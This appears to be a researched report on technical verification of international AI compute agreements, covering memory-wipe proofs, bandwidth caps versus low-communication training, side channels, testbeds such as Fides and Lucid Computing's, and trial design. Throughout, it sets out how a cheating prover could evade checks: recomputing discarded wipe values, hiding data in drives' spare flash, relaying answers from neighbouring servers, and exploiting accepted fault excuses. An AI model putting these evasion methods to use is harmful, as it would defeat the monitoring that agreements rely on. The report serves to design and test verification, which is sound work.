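Amodo Design started with a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer with 2 GB of memory and an attached solid-state drive. Operating systems normally prevent a program from overwriting memory that other software is using, so the engineers built the wiping program into a stripped-down version of Linux. When they misjudged which memory it could safely overwrite, the program or the whole machine crashed. The working version wiped the entire drive and more than 1,900 MB of the memory.

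The engineers then measured hashing speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. The simple method is very slow because most of the intermediate values are too easy to recalculate, so the program has to discard them. Filling 130 GiB takes 4.4 billion suitable values, but the processor has to calculate 9.1 trillion to get them. At the measured speed of 40.9 million a second, that would take about 61 hours.

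Splitting the memory into chunks makes the wipe much faster, because the processor can work on many chunks at once and smaller chunks produce fewer values to discard. But smaller chunks make a missing value quicker to recalculate. A cheating prover could calculate 40,900 hashes within the time limit of 1 millisecond, so Amodo chose chunks in which recovering a missing value takes at least 65,536 hashes. Scaling up from these tests, Amodo estimates that wiping a GB200 compute tray, one of the servers in Nvidia's GB200 racks, would take about 43 minutes, excluding its disks.

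The safety margin is small, because a prover that could hash 1.6 times as fast as Amodo's software could discard some values and recalculate them in time. Shortening the limit to 0.1 milliseconds would raise the necessary speed to 16 times Amodo's. A red team should therefore try to write the fastest possible hashing program that uses every processor in the server.

Disks are much slower to wipe. Amodo's 1 TB drive was advertised as writing 4,000 MB a second, but after about 12 GiB it slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB a second. Filling it took about 1 hour 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives at once might shorten this.

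Amodo had to correct its first published results because the original calculation left out the rule that the memory may be filled only with values that are slow to recalculate. A wipe without this rule would still pass a trial with an honest prover, because the memory would fill up and every answer would be correct. It would also finish sooner. Only a prover that discarded the values that are quick to recalculate and worked them out again on demand would reveal the mistake, so testers should write a cheating version of the program and check that it fails the test.

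### What a wipe can miss

Estimates of how much memory a wipe leaves untouched differ widely. Amodo forecasts less than 1 GiB in total once it has built a minimal version of Linux. One commentator read the same results as leaving about 110 TB across a full rack, counting spare flash memory inside the solid-state drives. A computer cannot normally use this spare memory, but a prover might reach it by rewriting the drives' control software.

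If Amodo's forecast held for each server, the remainder could store only a very small model. The spare flash is a much bigger problem, and the simplest solution may be to keep drives out of the servers. Amodo plans to study data center designs that do this. Without drives, wipes would take minutes instead of a day, but inspectors would have to open some servers to check for undeclared drives.

If the verifier wipes one machine at a time, the prover could also store its hidden model on another machine and copy it back later. The verifier must therefore wipe all connected machines at once, including network switches, which have their own memory. Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe the switches.

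The time limit does little to stop a server from getting help from a neighbouring one. Cankaya puts the time to read a server's own memory at 70 to 200 nanoseconds and the time to fetch data from another server at 1 to 2 microseconds. A limit of 1 millisecond is at least 500 times longer than that fetch, so a server could keep its hidden data and get the answers from an undeclared machine nearby. Amodo chose 1 millisecond as a cautious overestimate of the network delay, and a real wipe could use a shorter limit. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Until then, the verifier should disconnect the machines being wiped from everything else.

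Testers could check whether a wipe is complete by first hiding marked data in ordinary memory, a drive's spare flash, a network card, a switch and a second server. After the wipe, they would record which hiding places the challenges exposed and how much of the data they could still recover.

The verifier also has to decide how often to wipe. A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up 3 percent of the site's working time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for a wipe every few minutes, which is impossible if each one takes 43 minutes. Whether a longer interval is acceptable depends on how much data the prover can bring back between wipes.

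### Bandwidth limits

In ordinary training, servers share changes to the model's weights after every step over cables that carry about 400 GB a second between racks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates from Google's published figures that an average rack used for inference receives only about 20 KB of text a second. A verifier could remove the fast cables and cap the traffic on each rack's remaining connection.

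If the cap is 10 MB a second in each direction, a full update to a model with a trillion parameters (weights) would take about 28 hours to send, because the update is 1 TB at one byte per parameter. For a run with 10,000 updates, sending them all would take almost 32 years.

The cap would leave plenty of room for text, but it could block services that send or receive video. Testers can measure this by replaying real customer traffic through the limiting device. They should also try to get more data through the device than the cap allows, for instance by sending it in short bursts or many tiny packets.

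The assumption that training needs so much communication is harder to test. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets several groups of chips train separate copies of a model, with each group taking many steps before the groups combine their changes. Combining them every 30 steps cuts total traffic by a factor of 30.

SparseLoCo, described in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), also compresses the changes. Each group sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each change's value and 12 bits for its position. This takes 896 bits, while sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 131,072, so the update is about 146 times smaller. The group stores whatever it did not send and adds it to later updates.

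In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. The reported upload limit was 110 megabits (about 14 MB) a second, close to the cap in the example.

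The finished model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a conventional data center. It scored higher on a broad test of knowledge (67.1 against 65.6 percent) and lower on a test of everyday reasoning (80.6 against 84.3 percent). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models used different data and Llama 2 trained on nearly twice as much text. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the limited communication reduced the model's quality.

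The run was far below the frontier but large enough to matter for a strict treaty. It took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token. That is almost half the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

### How much a bandwidth limit slows training

How much the cap slows training depends heavily on the prover's method. As a rough example, suppose 30 racks, with about 2,000 chips in total, train a trillion-parameter model under the cap of 10 MB a second. Each step takes 10 seconds, and the racks compress their updates as in Covenant-72B. One compressed update is then about 27 GB and takes 46 minutes to send. If the racks send one update every 30 steps, and we count only the upload time, training takes about ten times as long as it would without a cap.

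The racks also have to receive updates. In Covenant-72B, every participant downloaded all the others' updates separately, which becomes slower as more participants join. A machine outside the capped racks could merge the updates and send back a single compressed one, though the Covenant run did not test this.

| Method | Computing per round | Data transfer per round | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
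| 30 steps, every rack downloads 29 updates | 5 minutes | 22 hours | about 265 times |
| 30 steps, an outside machine merges the updates | 5 minutes | 1.5 hours | about 19 times |
| 300 steps, an outside machine merges the updates | 50 minutes | 1.5 hours | about 3 times |

The table counts only time. The real slowdown is larger if the model learns less from each step because the racks rarely exchange updates, and smaller if the racks keep computing during transfers. A cap of 100 KB a second, which *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes as close to the minimum for current text services, would raise the last figure from 3 to about 180.

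Memory wipes make the prover's task harder. A rack limited to 10 MB a second can receive at most 864 GB of new data a day, less than a full set of changed weights for the trillion-parameter model. If the verifier wipes the rack daily and reloads only approved weights, the hidden model has to stay close to the approved one, or the prover has to compress the difference. A wipe also destroys the changes that SparseLoCo stores for later updates.

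Research on low-communication training is moving quickly, and several recent results would help a prover:

- **Tolerance of interruptions.** Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets groups of chips continue when others fail or fall behind. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips and frequent failures, splitting the chips into 16 groups raised the share of useful computing from 40 to 86 percent. A similar method might let training continue while the verifier wipes one group at a time.
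- **Looser coordination.** *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all copies of the model match exactly after each exchange. Results ranged from comparable with DiLoCo to closely matching it, and the method coped better with communication failures.
- **Less trial and error.** Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues (2026), in *DistP*, developed rules for reusing settings from a small model on a larger one. In their largest test, with 823 million parameters, these rules reduced the model's prediction error by 8.1 percent compared with existing settings.

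None of these results comes from a frontier-scale run. The Google DeepMind team simulated millions of chips but used only thousands, and the largest model in *DistP* has fewer than a billion parameters. Jovanović and colleagues found that when more groups share the same amount of training data, no single change to the learning rate (the size of each training step) fully compensates. Results with 4 or 20 groups may therefore not carry over to hundreds.

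Testers could measure the cap's effect directly by training the same model on the same data with and without the cap, using 4, 16, 64 and 256 groups. For each number of groups, they would report how much more time and computation the capped run needed to reach the same quality. They should let a red team choose the training method. They should also repeat the test as methods improve, since a cap that slows training a hundredfold today may slow it much less in a few years.

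### Leakage through physical side channels

A bandwidth cap works only if data has no other way out. Hidden equipment could send data by radio or sound, or through power lines or cooling water. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that enclosures, filters, deliberate noise, sensors and inspections could together reduce this leakage to kilobits per second. The parts would cost less than 1 percent of the price of the monitored cluster. The estimate comes from a three-week survey of published research, and nobody has built the system.

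At 5 kilobits a second, copying out a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years, and a single 27 GB training update would take about 1.4 years. But leaks add up across a site. MIRI's example design puts eight racks in each enclosure, so the example site would need about 174 enclosures. If each enclosure leaked a different part of the same trillion-parameter model at 5 kilobits a second, the whole model could get out in about three and a half months. So the verifier should set a limit for the whole site as well as for each enclosure.

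The audit room needs a much stricter limit because the verifier's own processors handle the prover's secrets there, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. The room may contain as few as three racks, so it is more practical to guard this closely than a whole data center.

The quantity to measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the strength of a hidden signal divided by the strength of the background noise. The most data a channel can carry is

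capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio).

Bandwidth here means the range of frequencies available to the sender. With a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz, the signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise to keep the capacity below 1 kilobit a second.

To check this, testers would place a transmitter of known strength inside a closed enclosure and measure how much of its signal gets out at each frequency. They would also find the strongest signal that the verifier's sensors fail to detect. These measurements and the level of deliberate noise give an upper limit on that channel's capacity, and adding the limits for all channels gives a total for the enclosure. The enclosure should contain working servers, because the openings they need for air, power and data cables are likely weak points.

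The total covers only the channels the testers thought of. MIRI expects that parties to an agreement would want to build a prototype and let a red team attack it. The red team should try to get a known file out unnoticed and report the highest rate it achieves.

### Accounting for idle capacity

The verifier can also use the sampled reruns to estimate how much computing or memory all the declared requests needed, then compare this with what the servers have to see how busy the declared work kept them. A proof of work accounts for computing in this way, and a proof of memory accounts for storage.

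*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets the target at more than 95 percent of computing, on the grounds that a state might hide about 5 percent of its chips anyway, so similar gaps at declared sites would add little. But a gap of 5 percent at the example site leaves room for a run on 2,000 chips, so the verifier would have to account for at least 98 percent there.

Ordinary inference does not use a chip that fully. When a model generates text, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and customers send fewer requests at night. The verifier could fill this idle time by giving the chips extra calculations whose answers it can check. This would use more electricity and could slow down customers' requests, so testers would need to measure both effects.

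Memory may be easier to account for than computing speed, because a chip's memory size is fixed while the speed it can reach depends on the task. The verifier could fill the unused memory with random data and demand pieces of it at unpredictable times, as in a wipe, while the server keeps working. A proof covering 95 percent of the memory in a 100-chip rack with 192 GB per chip would still leave 960 GB unchecked, enough for a large hidden model. But the model would have little room left for each request's working data, so it could not serve many requests at once.

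One of the open problems Cankaya lists is finding a challenge method that lets the prover operate mostly as normal. The research on resource accounting that Cankaya mentions was still unpublished. In a later edit to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, its author thought proofs of memory were probably workable and expected prototypes of some of the proposed measures within months.

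Testers could evaluate such a prototype by running hidden workloads that use 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent of a server's capacity during ordinary customer traffic. They would also need to run it for many days without hidden workloads to see how much its estimates vary. If those estimates vary by 4 percent from day to day, the verifier will usually miss a hidden workload of 2 percent.

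## Testing a complete scheme in a simulated or working facility

Parts that pass their own tests can still fail in combination, and a verifier at the example site would use taps, reruns, memory wipes, seals and power meters together. Suppose a tap misses one packet in a million. A bench test with 100,000 packets has a 90 percent chance of not revealing the fault. But if each fingerprint covers 150 packets, about one fingerprint in 6,700 will be wrong, and an audit of 3,000 fingerprints has a 36 percent chance of including at least one wrong one. An honest prover could then fail the audit even though the rerun software worked perfectly.

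Memory wipes can cause a similar problem. A wipe deletes the intermediate results that a server stores for conversations in progress. When the server restarts, it may recalculate them in different batches, which can change the rounding. Unless the log records the restart, later reruns of those conversations may not match.

Combining several checks may also give less protection than it seems to. If two checks each miss 10 percent of violations for unrelated reasons, only 1 percent of violations will escape both. But if both rely on the same clock and the prover can alter it, one attack defeats both. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that good assurance will probably need several approaches with different failure modes. A trial of the whole scheme can show whether the failure modes differ.

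### Four kinds of test facility

| Facility | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Whether the protocol is logically sound and detects the cheating its designers imagined | Whether real chips, cables and staff behave as the simulation assumes |
| Rack on a bench | Whether the devices work together, and what happens when engineers tamper with them | Whether the scheme copes with customers, repairs and software updates |
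| Live research cluster | False alarms and costs during ordinary work | Whether a rival state would trust the equipment |
| Joint exercise between states | Whether two rivals accept the same instruments, procedures and results | Whether either could detect the other's best methods of cheating |

A simulation can repeat a trial thousands of times overnight, while a trial on a live cluster runs in real time. Testers should therefore fix as many mistakes as they can in the cheaper facilities first. Cankaya's design makes this easier because it separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. Testers could record a week of traffic on a live cluster, then replay it through several versions of the audit room elsewhere.

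In a joint exercise, a state that finds a way to defeat the equipment has a reason to keep it secret for later use, and more money would not change that. If no successful attack is reported, this is therefore only weak evidence that the equipment can withstand either side's best attacks. Each state should also privately attack the equipment it will rely on as a verifier.

### A software simulation

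*Fides* is a small open-source simulation of a check that chips run only inference. It generates artificial records of a chip's activity, with the statistical patterns that training and inference usually produce. The simulated prover commits to each record, and the verifier then asks to see a random sample of events. In the demonstration, a device slips a training step into periods of inference and declares everything to be inference. The verifier has about a 46 percent chance of catching this in any one period, so over ten periods the chance is

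1 − 0.54^10 ≈ 99.8 percent.

In the run that the project describes, the verifier caught the device in the third period.

A second method requires a cryptographic proof that no forbidden operation appears in the record, and it caught the same cheat in all 20 trials. But whoever sets up the cryptography could keep a secret that lets them forge proofs, so a real system would need a trusted third party or a joint procedure for the setup.

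Both methods start from the record of events, so neither could detect a training step that the prover left out. The software passes 108 automated tests, but these cannot show whether a record from a real chip would be complete. *Fides* does not read activity from real chips, and its classifier is deliberately simple. If records of training on real hardware differ from the artificial ones, the classifier's success in the simulation will not carry over.

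The project's developers also could not install the software for TOPLOC, the close-matching method described earlier, because it was incompatible with other software on their system. They rewrote the algorithm from its source code, but the new version does not match the original bit for bit. Two governments that each write their own checking software could have the same mismatch.

### Lucid Computing's testbed

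Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial on a working cluster at a government-funded research institute. The first set-up adds verification equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each. It tests claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them, and which model they have loaded.

Each claim relies on different evidence. A small management board starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware of the other parts, gives the server an identity and signs its power readings. The processors and AI chips attest to the software and the model. A programmable network card and a traffic shaper limit network traffic and commit to measurements of it without storing its contents. Another computer in the cluster compares all these signals with a signed list of declared jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt is cryptographically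 linked to the previous one so that later changes can be detected.

The host institute runs the red team and sets the test plan. Lucid Computing, the builder, does not review the plan in advance, so it cannot prepare for the planned attacks. Before testing begins, the two agree on rules for publishing both failures and successes, so the builder cannot leave out embarrassing results. The red team will try to get in through debugging ports, replace the memory chips that hold firmware, forge attestations and power readings, send data by hidden routes, flood the system with traffic, and tamper with the hardware.

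The project has four acceptance targets:

- an error of at most 10 percent when estimating computing from power, compared with H100 benchmarks
- detection of an unauthorised change in the chips' location
- detection of network traffic above the approved limits
- repair of every vulnerability rated high or critical that the testers find

The first target is hard to interpret for a larger site. Ten percent of the example site's 100,000 chips is 10,000 chips, enough for five 2,000-chip training runs. The total error would be that large if every estimate were 10 percent too low for the same reason, but only about 30 chips if the errors on different chips were unrelated, because they would mostly cancel out. The testers should therefore report how much of the error the chips have in common, though 16 chips in two servers can give only a rough idea.

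The two detection targets have no published number of trials or limit on false alarms. Detecting a single move would satisfy the wording of the second target, but by the formula given earlier, the miss rate could still be as high as 95 percent. The fourth target depends on the red team's skill, since a weak team would find few flaws to repair.

Lucid Computing also says that the trial cannot detect undeclared chips elsewhere, that it can measure and limit side channels but not eliminate them, and that the result will not be good enough for a treaty. The project is due to last 18 months, and no test results appear to have been published by early December 2026. The project's most useful product may be the method of attack, which other teams could use on different equipment.

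### Amodo's pilot and status report

Amodo is building a pilot of a different design on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes how the pilot combines network taps with DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' method for checking how a model chose each token. The main difference from Lucid's approach is that the evidence comes from network traffic and reruns instead of the chips' own attestations. This should suit rivals who do not trust the chip's maker, but it requires secure machines for the reruns.

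The head of Amodo, writing as tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, places the pilot in Sheffield and suggests that Britain's AI Security Institute review it. The institute could also try to disguise training as inference, giving the pilot an outside attacker like the one Lucid's testbed has. The article acknowledges that Amodo would benefit commercially from such a program. No results from the complete pilot appear to be public. The correction to Amodo Design's memory-wipe figures illustrates why outsiders should attack the pilot, since a trial in which nobody tried to cheat would not have revealed the mistake.

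Amodo also published a status report on the 17 workstreams, or areas of engineering, that taps and recomputation need for *AI 2040: Plan A*. The summary in *Fides* counts four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain, which makes 18. At least one of those counts must be wrong. *Fides* and Lucid Computing between them give individual grades for 12 of the 17:

| Grade | Workstreams |
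|---|---|
| Active | Workarounds for reproducing inference; recomputation algorithms |
| Not started | New types of tap and bandwidth limits; software for reproducible inference; reproducible network traffic; red-teaming of recomputation |
| Not on track | Reporting of results; security of the recomputation servers; assurance that taps are properly installed; physical security and audits; devices that watch for hidden signals |
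| Uncertain | Memory wipes |

The other five are passive optical taps, traffic capture at the recomputation servers, the path from storage to the machines that run inference, shielding against side channels, and recomputation algorithms for frontier models.

Nine of the 12 graded workstreams had not started or were not on track. They include most of the work needed to turn an algorithm into a system that someone can install, guard and attack. A trial of a complete scheme could begin with temporary substitutes for the missing parts, such as a guard watching a cable, but its results would apply only to sites with the same substitutes.

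### A trial with planted violations

To test the claim that the example site runs only inference, testers could start with a pilot of ten server groups. The unit of the trial would be a group-day, meaning one group's work on one day. The trial could run as follows:

1. The prover and verifier agree in writing on the claim, the smallest violation that counts, the number of trials, and the limits on misses and false alarms.
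2. A third party randomly labels each group-day as honest, a violation or a technical fault. It gives both sides a commitment to this schedule, so that nobody can change it later.
3. The site serves real customers throughout. The red team also opens racks and restarts servers on honest days, so that its presence does not reveal the answer.
4. By a fixed deadline, the verifier judges each group-day to be clean, a fault or a violation.
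5. The third party reveals the schedule, and everyone can count the errors.

Agreeing on the limits first stops either side from adjusting a threshold to make the results look good. The verifier's staff should not know what share of days contain violations, because it is far higher in a trial than anyone would expect in normal operation.

Suppose the plan covers five methods of cheating: training logged as customer traffic, training in spare capacity, a cable that bypasses a tap, a meter that replays old readings, and servers missing from the declaration. The two sides want strong evidence that the verifier misses less than 10 percent of violations by each method. By the formula given earlier, detecting 29 out of 29 test violations by each method would provide that evidence.

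But such a strict plan would reject most good systems. If the true miss rate were only 2 percent, the system would have a 56 percent chance of catching all 29 violations by one method, and about a 5 percent chance of doing so for all five. With more trials, the plan can allow some misses and still rule out a 10 percent miss rate:

| Trials per method | Misses allowed per method | Total planted violations | Chance that a system with a 2% miss rate passes for all five methods |
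|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 145 | 5% |
| 46 | 1 | 230 | 26% |
| 89 | 4 | 445 | 84% |

The two sides also need to set a limit on false alarms. If they want strong evidence that fewer than 1 percent of honest group-days produce a false alarm, they could allow at most one in 473 honest group-days. A system with a true false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 group-days would pass this test 92 percent of the time. Adding the 445 group-days with violations brings the total to 918, which would take ten groups about 92 days, plus the time for planted faults.

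After the counted trials, the red team should have several weeks to try methods outside the list, including attacks that use weaknesses in two parts of the scheme at once.

### Telling a fault from cheating

The trial should measure attribution as well as detection, because only violations that investigators can attribute to the prover count towards deterrence. If the system flags 85 of 89 planted violations but investigators blame technical faults for 30 of the 85, the detection rate is 96 percent, but the rate that matters for deterrence is 62 percent.

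A wrongful accusation could end an agreement, so the third party should also plant real faults, such as defective memory, lost packets and a log with the wrong software version, and count how many the investigators mistake for cheating.

*Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*, the program for the May 2026 meeting, lists the related problem of distinguishing harmless optimisations from manipulation as an open question. No test will resolve every case, but the parties can agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch:

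1. Both sides seal the affected server and preserve the stored data, the fingerprints, the software and the logs before anyone makes repairs.
2. A second machine repeats the rerun. If the output now matches, the first rerun was probably at fault.
3. If it still does not match, technicians run known calculations on the original chip. A defective chip may fail these too, although some faults come and go.
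4. Investigators look for a pattern. Errors confined to one chip suggest a defect, while errors on many servers suggest a software problem or a false declaration.
5. If nobody finds the cause by an agreed deadline, the mismatch counts as unexplained, and the agreement limits how many of these a prover may have in a year.

The yearly limit lets the verifier act even if it cannot prove the cause of any single mismatch. Suppose the verifier checks 3,000 records a month and reruns of honest records fail to match once in 10,000 times. It should then expect 3.6 innocent mismatches a year. If ten unexplained mismatches in a year count as a violation, an honest prover would reach ten in about one year in 250. A prover that falsified 0.1 percent of its records would have about 40 mismatches a year and would almost certainly exceed the limit. These figures assume that faults are unrelated, so the agreement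 would need an exception for a shared cause that both sides confirm, such as a defective batch of chips.

A covert adversary would study the list of accepted excuses. It might falsify records only on servers with a history of memory errors, or break a cable just before an inspection. The red team should therefore imitate the most common faults, and the testers should report how often investigators accept the excuse.

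### Nuclear verification exercises

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is the best-known precedent for a technical trial between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it and disagreed about how to measure an explosion's size. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, the following month.

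The American method used an electrical cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the explosion's power. Both sides took measurements at both sites, so they could compare results. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. The experiment let each side see the other's equipment working on its own territory, though improving political relations also contributed to the agreement.

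Other exercises rehearsed inspections. In 2009 the UK–Norway Initiative staged the dismantling of a mock warhead in Norway. The partners swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain supplied the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the nuclear material, and the inspectors tracked it through the process. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on how a host could admit inspectors to a sensitive site without revealing secrets. The exercises helped the partners develop procedures, but they could not show whether inspectors would recognise a fake, because no real warhead was used.

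Field Test 34, an American exercise in 1967, was closer to a blind trial. Inspectors watched the dismantling of both real and fake weapons, with different degrees of access. More access helped them recognize the fakes but exposed more classified information. Britain studied the same tension between access and secrecy in mock weapons inspections at its sensitive sites from about 1988 to 1990. tomsmilton suggests those inspections as a model for AI experiments in British data centers.

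The analogy with AI holds best for procedures. Two states could each host a trial in which both attach their own taps to the same cable and compare the fingerprints. They could also swap roles, as Britain and Norway did, so that a prover's engineers learn what an inspector needs to see. Such an exercise would show whether the host's secrecy rules leave inspectors enough access to complete an audit.

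The analogy is weaker for detection, because the Joint Verification Experiment tested how accurately the two sides could measure explosions that both knew about and neither was trying to hide. An explosion is also a single event governed by stable physics, while a data center's software and workloads change constantly, so a successful AI exercise would need to be repeated after major changes. On the other hand, testers can stage hundreds of violations in a data center at modest cost, whereas the experiment had only two explosions.

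### Proposals for shared testbeds and prizes

Few teams can currently run such trials. tomsmilton estimated in August 2026 that only about 15 full-time engineers worldwide worked on AI verification, and that total spending on verification for international coordination had been less than £15 million. IFP puts the number of people in technical verification at barely 50, by optimistic measures. The equipment is also expensive. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a complete rack can cost over $3 million.

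IFP proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a consortium with industry to arrange shared testbeds, where teams could build, tamper with and break equipment. AI and cloud companies would donate some of the hardware. An ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. The consortium would also offer small prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as identifying workloads from telemetry or speeding up cryptographic proofs.

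One proposal is a contest in which teams would run real AI workloads under a series of mock agreements. Each team would receive a budget and a cluster drawing less than 1 MW, which is up to 800 chips at the example site's power use. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken it.

This would give the participants a reason to cheat, which the Joint Verification Experiment did not. The judges would need proof from any team that claims to have cheated unnoticed, such as a commitment to its plan beforehand and evidence of the result afterwards. Wrong accusations should carry a penalty, or teams will accuse each other after every technical fault. Even then, the contest would mostly reveal methods that the participants are willing to make public.

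For the next stage, IFP recommends a pilot data center that is fully verifiable and can run frontier workloads at an acceptable cost. Intelligence agencies and other skilled attackers would look for ways to evade its checks. IFP expects this to take several pilots. It also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund complete prototypes, as DARPA's predecessor did in Project Vela, which developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

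tomsmilton proposes that the British institute host joint experiments with governments and companies, and that countries plan international ones for 2027. The two proposals could complement each other. An American data center would provide scale, but a rival government might distrust results from a site where American agencies controlled both the equipment and the attacks.

### From 16 chips to 100,000

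Lucid Computing calls scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips an unsolved problem. It considers the hardest parts to be the number of devices in the data path and assuring their installation. If every server needed one management board and one special network card, the example site would need 25,000 devices. If 2 percent failed each year, technicians would replace 500 annually, and each replacement would be an opportunity to install an altered device.

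Placing taps only at the edges of server groups would require fewer devices. Cankaya notes that engineers can add taps at different levels of a network, including between a data center and the outside world. But taps farther from the chips reveal less about what happens between those chips, so the verifier would have to rely more on wipes or on accounting for idle capacity.

The number of false alarms also grows with the size of the site. The ten-group pilot's limit of one false alarm per 100 group-days would allow 2.5 false alarms a day across the example site's 250 groups.

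If the verifier could tolerate only one false alarm a month across the whole site, the false-alarm rate could be at most one per 7,500 group-days. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 22,500 group-days without a false alarm to show this. Collecting them would take more than six years with ten groups, but only 90 days with all 250. The final test of false alarms therefore has to run at full size, perhaps during a trial period in which alarms have no diplomatic consequences.

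Small testbeds also cannot run the most important workloads. Sixteen H100 chips have about 1.3 TB of memory in total, and *AViD Workshop 2026* puts the weights of the most powerful models at several terabytes. It adds that current confidential-computing features are generally unsuitable for such models. Attestation that works on Lucid's servers may therefore need a different design on a frontier cluster.

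Testers can increase the number of chips in steps and test different things at each size. Sixteen chips are enough for attacks on individual servers. With 400, testers can hide a cable among many others and wipe connected machines together. With several thousand, they can plant a 2,000-chip training run, spread it across groups of chips and see whether the verifier combines the weak signals from each group. The contest clusters that IFP proposes would be too small for this, so the pilot data center should have room for such a run alongside much more honest work.

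## Assumptions that must be taken on trust

A scheme could pass every trial at a pilot data center and still depend on six assumptions that no test can settle: that no secret facility exists, that the prover has no unknown way to cheat, that better algorithms will not make a few chips dangerous, that inspectors and staff stay loyal, that the verifier can tell from records what a workload was for, and that governments will act on evidence of cheating. The verifier can gather evidence for or against each assumption, and an agreement can limit the harm if one is false.

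### Secret facilities

To prove that no secret facility exists, the verifier would have to search every building, tunnel and stretch of seabed at once. An unsuccessful search is still evidence, but its weight depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the prover has a hidden site. If a search would find such a site 60 percent of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to

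(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9 percent.

If the search would succeed 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 17 percent. Repeating the same search adds little, because a disguise that works against one satellite will probably work against the next.

A more realistic aim is to set an upper bound on the size of a hidden site. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) did this for nuclear weapons by roughly estimating the largest undeclared stockpile or production activity that might escape detection. For AI, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. Electricity grid records would not rule out such sites either, because a site could generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on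 some aircraft carriers produce enough power for 100,000 H100s.

If a hidden site exists, control over new chips limits the damage because the prover cannot expand the site or replace its chips as they fail. The site therefore falls behind the monitored ones.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People may provide the best evidence of a secret site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, lists researchers, data center operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among those who might know about one. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the GPT-4 paper, 529 in the Llama 3 paper and 1,254 in the Gemini paper. These counts leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centers.

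By the sampling formula given earlier, if 287 people each have an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is 94 percent. But a prover could lower that chance to 18 percent by confining the secret to 20 people. It could also keep all 287 and vet them so carefully that each has only a 0.1 percent chance of reporting, which would lower the chance of at least one report to 25 percent. People also do not decide independently, since fear of punishment or loyalty to the state can silence everyone at once. As AI takes over more engineering work, a secret project will need fewer people.

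Baker and colleagues describe a whistleblower program that would work even if the prover watched its employees closely. The verifier secures a small office near the prover's site, and the prover regularly sends relevant employees there for visits of equal length, so nobody can tell who reported something. During a visit, employees can use a supervised computer to check the prover's declarations about their own work. An engineer who knows of no violation may still notice that a declaration gives the wrong number of chips for a project.

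The program could also offer asylum and money. In 2023 the SEC, the American financial regulator, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million under a scheme that pays 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. Paying only for confirmed reports would discourage false ones. Testers can ask volunteers to report a planted violation and see whether the prover identifies who reported it. But the volunteers do not risk prison or their families' safety, so this test cannot show how many employees would report a real violation.

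Interviews might expose people who would never volunteer information, for example when two engineers give conflicting accounts of the same week. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes funding research into lie detection and using lie detection on high-risk researchers and officials. Baker and colleagues agree that reliable lie detection would make interviews more useful, but they decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

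Intelligence agencies can work without the prover's cooperation. They can look for payments for rented chips, watch whom a suspected project hires, or run sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert project. Nuclear inspectors already depend on help from intelligence agencies. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that inspectors receive voluntary tips from national agencies about possible secret sites, and Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations this way rather than through its own inspections.

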